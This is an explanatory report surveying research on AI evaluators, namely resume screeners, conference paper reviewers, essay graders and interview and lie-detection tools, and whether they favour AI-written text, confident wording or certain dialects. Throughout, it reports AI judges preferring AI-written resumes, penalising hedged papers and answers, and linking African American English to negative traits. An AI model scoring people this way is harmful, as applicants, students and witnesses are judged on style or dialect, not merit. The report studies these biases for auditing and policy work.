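Xu and colleagues simulated a hiring round to estimate the effect on a shortlist. They drew five candidates from one occupation and gave the judge ten summaries: the five human-written originals and the judge's own version of each. The judge picked and ranked the best four. They ran this simulation 30 times for each of the 24 occupations with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. An unbiased judge would on average choose two human summaries and two of its own.

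Averaged over the three judges, the AI versions were between 23 and 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The difference was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and automobile work. Taken literally, "60 percent more likely" means that the AI versions took about 2.5 of the four places and the human ones 1.5. An applicant who wrote her own summary would then have a 31 percent chance of an interview instead of 40 percent. But the researchers use the same phrase elsewhere for the difference between two rates. If 60 percent is the difference between the two groups' shares of the places, the AI versions took about 3.2 places and the human ones 0.8, and her chance would be 16 percent.

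The simulation is harsher than a real applicant pool in one respect, because every candidate competes against a copy of herself with the same career. Real applicants differ in experience, and a much better record can outweigh a less polished paragraph. But real pools are much larger, so more applicants will be close to the cutoff, where even a mild preference matters.

The effect also depends on the mix of summaries. In the simulation, the judging model wrote exactly half of them. If nearly every applicant used AI, they would mostly compete with one another, and the advantage over human-written resumes would help each of them very little. The few who wrote unaided would bear the whole disadvantage. Xu and colleagues worry about a "lock-in" effect, in which the dominant model's style becomes the norm in applicant pools and reinforces its own advantage.

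### Evidence from commercial screening tools

Xu and colleagues did not observe any employer's system. The models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and employers who use language models have probably moved on to newer ones. Much more recent models still favored their own answers in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, but that study doesn't show how those models treat resumes written by people.

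The closest thing to a test of real products is an investigation of two AI recruitment platforms by the campaign group Privacy International, described in *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026). Generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. This answers the objection that AI summaries may have done better in the laboratory study because they often contained more facts, since the AI-written CVs in this investigation contained fewer.

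The investigation also found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. That is a fault in itself, and it makes the comparison less certain, since a difference of a few points between two CVs could be noise unless the testers scored each one many times. Testing two platforms also can't show how common the preference is. The result is still important because it shows that the preference can persist in a finished product, with whatever instructions and safeguards the vendor has added.

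Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports much larger field data on another kind of bias. It covers 4 million applications by 3.4 million people to 150 employers, all assessed by one vendor's tool. It found racial disparities in many positions, and also that the tool rejected the same people wherever they applied. The study was not designed to compare AI-written with human-written applications, but its second finding supports the concern that when employers share an evaluator, the same preferences affect applicants at each of them.

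How many applicants this affects depends on how many employers use such tools, and estimates differ widely. Stanford HAI estimates that 90 percent of US employers use AI to sort and rank applicants, while Hale (2026) reports that over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment. The figures probably count different things, since a simple keyword filter and a language model that scores prose can both be called AI screening. Only the language model could have the preference that Xu and colleagues measured.

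### When better writing helps the employer

A preference for AI-assisted resumes would be partly justified if the assistance helped employers choose, and there is good evidence that it can. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), which Xu and colleagues cite, ran a field experiment with nearly half a million job seekers in an online labor market and gave some of them algorithmic help with their writing. Those who got the help were 8 percent more likely to find work. If the tool had made weak candidates look strong, the employers who hired them should have been less satisfied, but they were not. The researchers conclude that clear writing makes it easier to see what a candidate can do.

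The experiment shows that human employers also reward assisted writing, at least when they don't know about the assistance, so an AI judge that does the same is not necessarily biased. But the experiment tested help with a person's own resume, and the effect was modest. It is little evidence that a judge is unbiased when it prefers the AI version nine times out of ten.

Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for freelance work. Before language models, employers would pay more for a worker whose letter was tailored to the job, because tailoring took effort and better workers put in more of it. Employers stopped paying extra once anyone could produce a tailored letter in seconds. The researchers estimated that if letters carried no information about ability, workers in the top fifth for ability would be hired 19 percent less often and those in the bottom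 fifth 14 percent more often.

The two results are compatible. Writing can help an employer understand a candidate's record, and it can also be a sign of effort or skill. AI help makes the record easier to understand but destroys the writing's value as a sign of either. An AI judge that rewards polish does worst when most applicants can achieve the same polish, because polish then no longer distinguishes good candidates from weak ones.

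Applicants have quickly adopted AI tools. About 84 percent of candidates for early-career finance jobs use AI to prepare applications or interview answers, according to a report by the training company AmplifyME cited in The Star's *Picture-perfect AI resumes push firms back to tests, referrals* (2026). *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (Cawley, 2026) describes some applicants reworking their resumes to get past the first automated stage. Applications per job have also more than doubled since 2022, according to data from the hiring-software company Greenhouse cited in FT中文网's *Recruiters turn to AI in quest to find the perfect connection*. In the same article, someone in the industry complains of "less and less signal".

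### Human readers who distrust AI prose

Many human recruiters, unlike the AI judges, prefer applications that seem to be written by a person. *UK Employers Seek Typos to Spot AI-Written Applications*, by the consultancy BCG, reports that 69 percent of the UK business leaders surveyed preferred applications with minor mistakes, such as spelling errors, because these reassured them that a person had done the writing. Typos are poor evidence of ability, however, and an applicant can ask a model to add them. Only 14 percent of the leaders encourage candidates to use AI in applications, although 91 percent encourage or require employees to use it.

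This suspicion also affects people who wrote every word themselves. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, November 2026) reported a study in which 90 percent of recruiters admitted rejecting real candidates they took for AI. The figure counts recruiters who have ever done this, so it doesn't show how many candidates they rejected. People who naturally write in an even, formal style are presumably among those most at risk.

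An applicant may therefore face two evaluators with opposite preferences. The AI screener could reject the bookkeeper's plain summary, while a version written by a language model could pass the screener but annoy the manager who reads it next. She can't know which of them will decide. If the software rejects most applicants before a person looks, using AI is the safer choice for her, even though managers say they dislike it. Clark (2026) calls the result a hiring arms race in *What if the HR department's AI prefers resumes written by AI?*

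Some employers have responded by giving less weight to written applications. The Star describes firms returning to tests and personal referrals. Tests can measure something relevant to the job, but referrals come from current employees, who are likely to know people similar to themselves. An employer that uses referrals to avoid an AI screener's bias may bring back the human preference for similar people that Rivera found in elite firms. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025) replaced a long written application with a tailored AI conversation for its 2026 graduate recruitment.

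### Whether discrimination law applies

Anti-discrimination law in the United States protects characteristics such as race, sex, religion and national origin, but not how someone wrote a resume. An employer therefore doesn't break these rules merely by favoring AI-written resumes. SHRM's *AI vs. AI* explains that employers may be liable when an AI tool produces discriminatory results based on protected characteristics, and that they remain responsible even if the vendor promised that the tool was unbiased.

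The law can reach the preference indirectly, if it leads to worse results for a protected group. US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which Stanford HAI applied to its data. It flags a job when one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose a screener advances 50 percent of AI-assisted applications and 25 percent of the others. In one group, 80 percent of applicants use AI, and in another, 40 percent do. The selection rates are then

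first group: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% = 45%

second group: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 25% = 35%

The second rate is 78 percent of the first, so the rule would flag this job even though the screener has no information about anyone's group. The employer could still defend the tool by showing that what it measures is relevant to the work. That would be difficult if the difference came from the style of a summary, except perhaps in jobs that involve similar writing.

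If both groups used AI equally often, their selection rates would be the same and the rule would show no disparity, however strongly the screener favored AI text. Xu and colleagues warn that if some social or language groups have less access to AI tools, this preference could put them at a disadvantage, but the resumes in their study were anonymous and they did not measure this.

An audit can also miss disparities if it pools results across jobs. When Stanford HAI's researchers pooled all of the vendor's recommendations, the racial disparities disappeared, because high recommendation rates for a group in some jobs offset low rates in others. When they looked at each job separately, they found that 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the tool had an adverse impact on their group. Pooling could hide a preference for AI writing in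 the same way, especially since that preference seems to vary by occupation.

New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, but these only compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could pass every year while rejecting most people who write their own resumes. Xu and colleagues propose adding a test for self-preference to these audits and requiring employers to disclose AI screening. Given their results, an audit would do better to measure the preference for AI text in general, since a test limited to text from the screener's own model could miss most of it.

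Rules about automated decisions may be more useful to these applicants, because they don't depend on belonging to a protected group. Under UK data protection law, people can contest a significant decision made about them entirely by software and ask for a person to review it. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for hiring systems, including accuracy and human oversight, and a system that rewards prose style over qualifications might not meet them. But those requirements have been delayed from August 2026 to December 2027, according to The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV* (2026). Both approaches also rely on someone noticing the problem, and rejected applicants seldom learn their scores and almost never see how an AI-written version of the same resume would have scored.

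## Whether AI graders and reviewers favor AI-written essays and papers

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, keeps every submitted paper online with its reviews and ratings, including the papers it rejects. Many of its authors and reviewers now use language models, so researchers can check real decisions for a preference for AI-written papers over human-written ones. Schools and universities publish much less about their marking, and the evidence on student essays is weaker.

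### Reviews written with AI help

At the conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, three or four reviewers usually rate each paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair then reads the reviews and recommends whether to accept it. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined over 125,000 paper-review pairs from these conferences. They had no record of who had used AI, so they estimated AI use from vocabulary. Language models use some words more often than researchers do, and the method calculates what share of a text would have to come from a model to explain its mix of words. They called a text AI-assisted if this share was above 15 percent. At ICLR 2025, about 3 percent of papers and 27 percent of reviews were AI-assisted by this measure.

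The table shows the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Unaided review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews to both kinds of paper, but the gap was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. This figure is a difference between two differences, like the measure of in-group bias in court judges. It stayed at 0.38, with a margin of error of 0.16, after the researchers adjusted for each paper's research area.

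However, the two rows contain different papers. Unaided reviewers rated the AI-assisted papers almost a point lower than the others, perhaps because less experienced authors rely more on AI. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared reviews of the same paper, using the 10,945 papers with at least one AI-assisted review and one unaided review. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were higher than in unaided reviews by 0.34 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.24 points for other papers. This reduced the extra boost for AI-assisted papers from 0.38 points to 0.10, which is only weak evidence of a real difference.

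### How leniency can look like favoritism

The remaining 0.10 points can arise without favoritism. Sharma and colleagues used one unaided review of each paper to measure its quality, then compared the paper's other reviews. When that first review gave a paper 3 or less, scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in unaided ones. For better papers, the difference was close to zero. AI-assisted papers were also more likely to be weak, with 173 of 333 (52 percent) rated 3 or less, compared with 2,595 of 9,436 other papers (27.5 percent).

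Suppose that AI-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to every weak paper, whoever wrote it, and nothing to any other paper. The average bonus is then

AI-assisted papers: 0.52 × 0.45 = 0.23 points

other papers: 0.275 × 0.45 = 0.12 points

AI-assisted papers gain 0.11 points more, about as much as in the real data, even though these imaginary reviewers ignore who wrote the paper. The rest of the original 0.38 points disappeared when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, so it presumably came from differences between the papers that got AI-assisted reviews and those that didn't.

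One result is harder to reconcile with this account. When the researchers repeated their first analysis on middling papers only, AI-assisted reviews still favored AI-assisted papers by about 0.5 points. But that analysis, like the first, compares different papers. In comparisons of reviews of the same middling paper, the differences were +0.08 points for papers rated 5 and −0.09 for papers rated 6, neither distinguishable from zero. Each group contained only about 65 AI-assisted papers, so the comparisons could have missed a modest preference.

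The study also can't show what the models preferred, because a person chose each rating. Some reviewers may have formed their own opinion and used a model only to tidy the prose. Sharma and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o review several hundred papers alone. It rated nearly all of them 6 or 7. Compared with human reviewers of the same ICLR papers, it rated AI-assisted papers about 0.6 points more generously than others, but a reviewer that barely distinguishes between papers will always produce such a gap when people rate one group lower. If it rates every paper 6.5, it is 2.5 points above the human rating for a paper people rated 4, but only 1.5 points above for one they rated 5. Among accepted papers, where people had rated the two groups about equally, GPT-4o showed no such gap.

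Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found the same leniency in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*. They had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers, and it inflated the ratings of papers that people had rated low but agreed more closely with people on those they had rated higher.

AI reviewers are sometimes stricter than human ones. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the existing reviews of 230 papers and asked for a final decision, it accepted 19 percent, while the conference had accepted 47 percent. But given the same ratings, area chairs who wrote their reports with AI help had about 24 percent higher odds of accepting a paper than other chairs. The chairs may simply have used AI more often for acceptances, which need less detailed criticism than rejections.

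### A simulated conference

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written papers received higher scores than human-written ones in a simulation whose latest version uses recent models as reviewers. They took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics. They gave each paper's keywords to two DeepSeek models, which searched the literature, chose an idea, designed an experiment and wrote a paper. The models predicted the results rather than running the experiments. The researchers capped each predicted improvement at the improvement in the matching human paper, so that an AI paper couldn't score higher by inventing better results.

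An AI judge then played every role in the review: three reviewers, the authors replying to them, and the area chair. A paper counted as accepted if its average score was at least 6 out of 10.

| AI reviewer | Human papers: score | AI papers: score | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
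| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

All three reviewers scored the AI papers higher, by 0.14 to 0.33 points. GPT-5.5 had the largest gap even though DeepSeek models had written the papers, so a preference for the reviewer's own model family is unlikely to explain the higher scores.

The researchers tested whether the AI papers deserved their scores by having people judge the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had favored the AI paper most, by about 0.8 points on average. Two people with graduate-level training in computer science judged each pair without being told which paper was AI-written. They preferred the human paper in 56.7 percent of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3 percent, and called the rest ties.

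This check is too small to support a strong conclusion. Of the 30 judgments, 17 (56.7 percent) favored the human papers, ten favored the AI papers, and three were ties. If the annotators had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four.

A bigger problem is that the researchers chose the pairs with the largest gaps in favor of the AI paper. Every reviewer makes random errors, and errors favoring the AI paper are most likely in those pairs, so people would disagree with many of the verdicts even if the reviewer were impartial. The test would have been fairer if the researchers had sampled pairs at random or had also included the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favor of the human paper. The check is a reason to distrust the AI reviewers' most extreme verdicts, but it is weak evidence that they overrate AI papers in general.

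In another of the study's tests, a model polished 40 percent of the text of human-written papers without changing their results, and the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Some of that gain may be fair, since reviewers are supposed to assess clarity. But the rise is about as large as the score gap between human and AI papers, so wording alone could account for much of that gap.

The subject of a paper mattered even more. Li, Gu and colleagues matched papers about the failures or risks of AI models with papers that proposed new methods and had the same ratings from human reviewers. The AI reviewers scored the papers about failures or risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. The AI-written papers kept a positive tone in their abstracts even when they used many negative words. AI reviewers may therefore favor an upbeat paper regardless of who wrote it.

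### Rewriting a paper to sound more or less certain

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, tested tone directly. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of them accepted and half rejected, in four ways each. One pair of versions differed in how certain the author sounded. For example, "is challenging" became "appears challenging" in the hedged version. The other pair imitated the English of native and non-native speakers, with a wider or narrower vocabulary but no grammatical mistakes. The instructions prohibited changes to claims, numbers or technical terms, and automated checks found that the content had stayed largely the same. Six AI reviewers then rated every version separately.

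The native and non-native versions received nearly identical scores, and none of the six reviewers reliably preferred either. Four rated the native versions higher for clarity, but not overall. The rewrites differed enough for a bias to show up, since GPT-5.5 preferred the native version almost seven times as often as the non-native one when the researchers told the reviewers to give substantial weight to style.

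However, expressed certainty affected all six reviewers. The last two columns show how often each version got the higher score. The two versions tied on the remaining papers.

| AI reviewer | Original | Confident version | Hedged version | Confident version won | Hedged version won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 40% | 6% |
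| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 36% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 36% | 10% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 55% | 19% |

Average scores mostly differ by less than half a point, but that can change whether a paper is accepted. With the acceptance threshold at 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21 percent of the papers only in the confident version and 3 percent only in the hedged version.

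Follow-up tests by Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that this is mainly a penalty for hedging, though the researchers describe it as a reward for confidence. The original papers contained 1.5 hedges, such as "may" or "suggests", per thousand words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the hedged versions, so the hedged versions were much further from normal academic prose. Only two of the six reviewers scored the confident version reliably above the original, while all six scored the hedged version below it. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores from all three reviewers tested, while removing emphatic words such as "clearly" lowered scores from only one. Adding emphatic words to the hedged versions lowered their scores further.

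The reviewers rated the confident versions of these papers higher for soundness and evidence, even though the evidence had not changed. One defense is that reviewers can't rerun an experiment, so an author's doubts about a result are a reason to trust it less. But scoring papers this way gives authors a reason to overstate their findings and penalizes those who are properly cautious.

Comparing the rewrites with the original papers also tests whether AI reviewers prefer AI prose to human prose, though the researchers don't emphasize this comparison. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewrites, so reviewers that favored AI prose should have scored even the native and non-native versions above the originals. Five of the six reviewers scored those versions within about 0.2 points of the originals, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them about 0.6 points lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't favor Opus 5's wording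 either, though both are Claude models. These results conflict with *LLM-REVal*, which found a gain from polishing.

The test has weaknesses, however. More than half of the sentences in these versions were identical to the originals, and some authors had probably used AI themselves. Claude also deleted every mention of an appendix, which may have made the papers look less thorough.

The AI reviewers agreed with people only moderately. Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured how close each reviewer's score came to the average of a paper's human reviewers, with 1 as perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.88, GPT-5.5 0.81 and Gemini 0.79, compared with 0.84 for a human reviewer whose own score they left out of the average. This measure favors reviewers that stay near the middle of the scale, because they are seldom far wrong, so Claude's higher result may not mean it judges papers better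 than a person does. On the harder test of telling good papers from bad ones, Claude's scores would put an accepted paper ahead of a rejected one about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Student essays

Researchers could test for the same preference in schools by comparing a language model with human readers, as Laurito and colleagues did. Both would grade the same student and AI essays without knowing who wrote them. The published evidence is limited, and the closest studies each lack some part of this test.

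The human marks are essential because people often prefer AI essays too. *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023) found that teachers rated ChatGPT's essays above students'. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three students of Korean language and literature score six student essays and 24 AI essays out of 100. The AI essays averaged 18 points more, and all three readers gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. Student essays led or tied for first on creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers disagreed most about those qualities. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates how a marking scheme that gives many points for correctness will favor AI essays, whether a person or an AI applies it.

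The best comparison with human marks involves e-rater, an older kind of software that the testing company ETS uses alongside its human raters. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten language models write 2,000 essays for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Both e-rater and trained human raters scored the essays from 0 to 6, and the human raters didn't know that any were AI-written. E-rater gave all ten models higher average scores than the human raters did. GPT-4o's essays averaged 5.32 from e-rater and 4.67 from the human raters. The largest gap was for an early Llama model, whose essays averaged 4.04 from e-rater and 1.82 from the human raters.

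E-rater is not a language model, so neither self-recognition nor low perplexity can explain these scores. It measures features such as grammar, organization and word length. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, explains that ETS trained it on human essays, in which good grammar usually accompanies good reasoning. AI essays have good grammar but not always good reasoning. An evaluator can therefore overrate AI text simply because it relies on signs of quality that AI can easily produce.

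An early study suggested that familiarity plays a role. *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues, 2023) trained several kinds of scoring software on human essays, then tested them on both human essays and essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Programs built on BERT and similar language models scored the GPT essays 10 to 15 percent higher than the human ones, while older kinds of software scored the human essays considerably higher. The researchers suggest that the language models had been trained on similar text. The two kinds of software can't both be right, but nobody marked the GPT essays by hand, so we can't tell which one is.

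Evidence on how current language models grade AI essays is even weaker. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, found that language models graded Estonian trial exams about as well as human examiners did. Students wrote the essays, so the result doesn't show how the models would grade AI writing. Carlos Fenollosa, a teacher, wrote on a personal blog that a language model had rated reports clearly written with ChatGPT above better ones by students. This is one person's experience, and Fenollosa knew or guessed which reports were written with ChatGPT.

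Tests that use only student-written work show what AI graders reward. A team led by the University of Cambridge had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash grade 761 psychology essays that examiners at three British universities had already marked. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the models gave higher marks for length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences, and agreed with one another much more than with the examiners. They also marked weak essays too high and excellent ones too low. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes the same pattern in ChatGPT's marks for 50 bioscience essays.

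These habits could raise or lower an AI essay's mark. The grader would probably overrate an AI essay that is long, varied in vocabulary and thin in argument, but mark down an outstanding one as it does any outstanding essay. Inflated marks for AI essays would not by themselves show favoritism, because weak student essays get inflated marks too.

### Students writing in a second language

Non-native English made no difference to the conference papers, but those rewrites contained no errors, while students' second-language writing often contains some. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) altered 180 answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing with grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. The effect on grades depended on the subject and the kind of alteration, and it remained when the prompt told the grader not to be biased.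 Fairness also depends on the subject, because a marker can reasonably take off points for grammar in an English essay but not in a mathematical proof.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that language models marked the mechanics of writing strictly. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the models may have compared every student with an ideal native speaker because they had no information about who the students were, whereas human markers often do and adjust their expectations. This could plausibly put second-language students at a disadvantage, but the size of the risk is unknown.

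### Favoritism, leniency or a dislike of hedging

Data from real conferences are much stronger evidence of leniency toward weak papers than of favoritism toward AI text. The penalty for hedging has the clearest causal evidence because researchers changed the wording and little else, but they did so in experiments. Nobody has checked whether AI-assisted reviews at real conferences are also harsher on hedged papers. Researchers could use conference records to check this by counting the hedges in each paper and comparing its AI-assisted reviews with its unaided ones.

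A small preference for AI prose may still exist, and it would not necessarily contradict the very large preferences that Xu and colleagues found for AI-written resumes. Their judges compared short paragraphs in pairs, which can magnify a slight preference, whereas these reviewers rate one long paper at a time. In *LLM-REVal*, for example, GPT-5.5 rated the AI papers only 0.33 points higher on average, but those same scores put the AI paper ahead of its human match in 47 percent of pairs and behind in only 19 percent.

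Authors who use AI can also benefit from reviewers who have no preference for AI prose. ICML's 2026 policy asks authors and reviewers how much AI use they accept and matches them based on their answers. Sharma and colleagues warn that this could get more weak AI-assisted papers accepted, because it would send them to the reviewers most lenient toward weak work.

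## How AI evaluators treat people's speech, interviews and testimony

Some AI evaluators score job interviews, often from a transcript, and others assess the arguments in legal disputes. They might favor people who talk or reason like a language model, but no published experiment appears to have tested this directly. As with resumes, researchers could do so by collecting answers that people gave without AI help and that human interviewers rated equally good, then checking whether the model gave higher scores to the answers most like its own.

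The existing evidence is indirect. Researchers have compared dialects, confident and hesitant answers, and strong and weak legal arguments, but in each case the speakers or texts differ in other ways besides how closely they resemble the model.

### Dialect

Psychologists study attitudes to dialect with the matched-guise method, in which listeners rate one person speaking in two ways without knowing that it is the same person. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues applied this method to language models with text in African American English and Standard American English. According to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), the models linked African American English to traits more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The models were also more likely to suggest convicting speakers of African American English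 in hypothetical trials. When the prompt named the speaker's race instead of using dialect, the models' descriptions were more favorable.

Larger models showed no less of this prejudice. Training on human ratings of answers, which developers use to make models more helpful and polite, widened the gap between the two results. The models learned to describe a named group favorably but kept their associations with its dialect, so a test that only changes the stated race would miss the prejudice.

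Kondapally and Smerdon (2026) also found this bias in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, which used tweets with the same intent in both dialects. The bias was larger when a model compared the two tweets side by side than when it rated each alone, and larger still when the prompt named the dialects. Extra training reduced the bias for some traits in single ratings but didn't consistently reduce it in side-by-side comparisons. An interview tool could therefore pass a bias test on single answers and still disadvantage some speakers when it compares applicants.

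A preference for familiar text could explain part of this. African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major training datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), partly because filters remove it. Models presumably predict it less accurately as a result. But unfamiliarity alone would not lead a model to associate a dialect with old racial stereotypes. Models probably learned those stereotypes from what people have written, and both causes can harm the same speaker.

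### Interview answers

The closest study of job interviews is *Invisible Filters*, by Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues. They recorded 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland, replaced names and places in the transcripts with placeholders, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score them. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's median hireability score was 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and 3.25 for the UK and Irish ones. Its median storytelling scores were 2 and 3. Gaps of 0.44 points in hireability and 0.83 in storytelling remained after adjusting for vocabulary, sentence length, readability and the use of hedging or assertive words.

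These gaps may not be bias. The Indian participants were all university students aged 18 to 23, while half of the other group were 30 or older and probably had more experience to talk about. The transcription software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents. No human recruiters scored the same transcripts, so there is no standard to compare the models with. When the researchers added names that signaled gender, caste or region to 50 of the Indian transcripts, the scores did not reliably change. The original transcripts gave no names, so any unfair treatment of the Indian applicants would have been a response to how they spoke or what they said.

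Among answers with sentences of similar length, those with longer words scored higher. Language models also tend to use long words, so this is weak evidence that people who talk more like a model do better. But it is a correlation with a single feature, and sentence length and readability were so closely related in these data that their separate effects are uncertain.

There is better evidence on hesitant speech. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models score confident and hedged answers of equivalent quality to the same ten interview questions. The models consistently preferred the confident answers. AI reviewers also penalized hedging in conference papers. Rao and colleagues found no reliable link between hedging and scores, perhaps because real speech contains less hedging than answers written for an experiment. In an interview, a penalty for hedging could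 lower the scores of more accurate answers. An applicant who says "I think we cut costs by about a tenth" may be describing an uncertain estimate more honestly than one who leaves out "I think" and "about".

AI evaluators may also underrate brief answers. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's ratings of answers in research interviews with people's ratings. The ratings agreed well overall, but the researchers examined 40 excerpts on which they differed most. In ten, the participant gave a short reply such as "No. Not really," which GPT-5.4 mostly rated lower than people did. In 19, participants used their own group's language without explaining it, such as Marines who referred to "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war). Language models usually answer at length and explain their terms, so these participants spoke very differently from a model. Because the excerpts are the worst cases,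 they don't show how often such disagreements occur.

### How people change for an AI assessor

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, studied how people present themselves when they know that an AI will assess them. According to the Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, people in this situation emphasize their analytical side and play down their intuition because they believe that AI values analysis most. The University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* warns that employers may end up favoring applicants who present themselves in an AI-friendly way over those best suited to the job.

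That outcome occurs only if the applicants' belief is correct. Applicants who act analytical gain an advantage if AI evaluators do reward that manner, but otherwise they hide other strengths for no benefit. Either way, the employer learns less about how the applicants differ. Telling applicants about the AI doesn't solve this problem and may cause it, since they can adapt only if they know about the AI. Goergen and colleagues point out that new laws require organizations to tell people when they use such tools.

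The effect also makes it harder to test whether AI evaluators favor people who resemble them. An applicant may sound like a model because she expects a model to evaluate her, so researchers would need to record her answers before telling her whether a person or a model will judge them.

### Judging honesty

A court or border agency may also want to know whether a speaker is telling the truth. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were lying. They varied the length and type of statement, the format the model received, the share of lies and the model's persona. Its highest accuracy was 57.7 percent, on truths and lies about feelings toward friends, close to the 54 percent people average. Michigan State University (2025) describes the studies as having over 19,000 AI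 participants, but these were all one model in different personas, so the number doesn't show how other models would perform.

An AI evaluator's accuracy can also differ greatly between liars and honest people. Ground News' *How AI Personas Could Be Used to Detect Human Deception* (2025) reports that the model correctly identified 85.8 percent of lies but only 19.5 percent of truths. If 20 of 100 witnesses were lying, a model with those rates would catch about 17 of the liars but wrongly label about 64 of the 80 honest witnesses as liars. An ordinary human observer would wrongly label about 31 of the 80.

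Other models have instead leaned toward believing people. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock found that AI models believed between 67 and 99 percent of statements, compared with 59 to 64 percent for people. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, believed fewer statements than other models but still more than people did. Several advanced models of that time identified truths well but lies poorly. So an honest witness's chance of being believed depends heavily on which model the court uses and how the court uses it, even if every model is about equally bad at telling lies from truths.

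Other systems try to detect lies from people's faces. From 2016 to 2019, the EU funded iBorderCtrl, a project to develop an automated interview for travelers. An animated border guard asked questions through a webcam while software scored small facial movements for signs of deception. The project ran trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Its developers reported about 76 percent accuracy in an early test, but the test included only 32 people, so the true figure could plausibly be under 60 percent or nearly 90. People who watch silent video detect lies barely better than chance. A camera can record movements they overlook, but better measurement won't help much if lying hardly changes the face.

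Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers, schools and universities from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban also protects job applicants, and the delay to the Act's requirements for hiring systems doesn't affect it. But it doesn't cover emotions inferred from text alone, so an employer can still use a model that reads a transcript and marks down a nervous-sounding answer. The Act classifies lie detectors used at borders or in police work as high-risk rather than banning them, so they must meet requirements such as human oversight.

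### The case that a machine is fairer

The alternative to an AI evaluator is usually a person, and people are often swayed by manner, fatigue and first impressions, so even a biased AI evaluator could be fairer to applicants than the recruiter it replaces.

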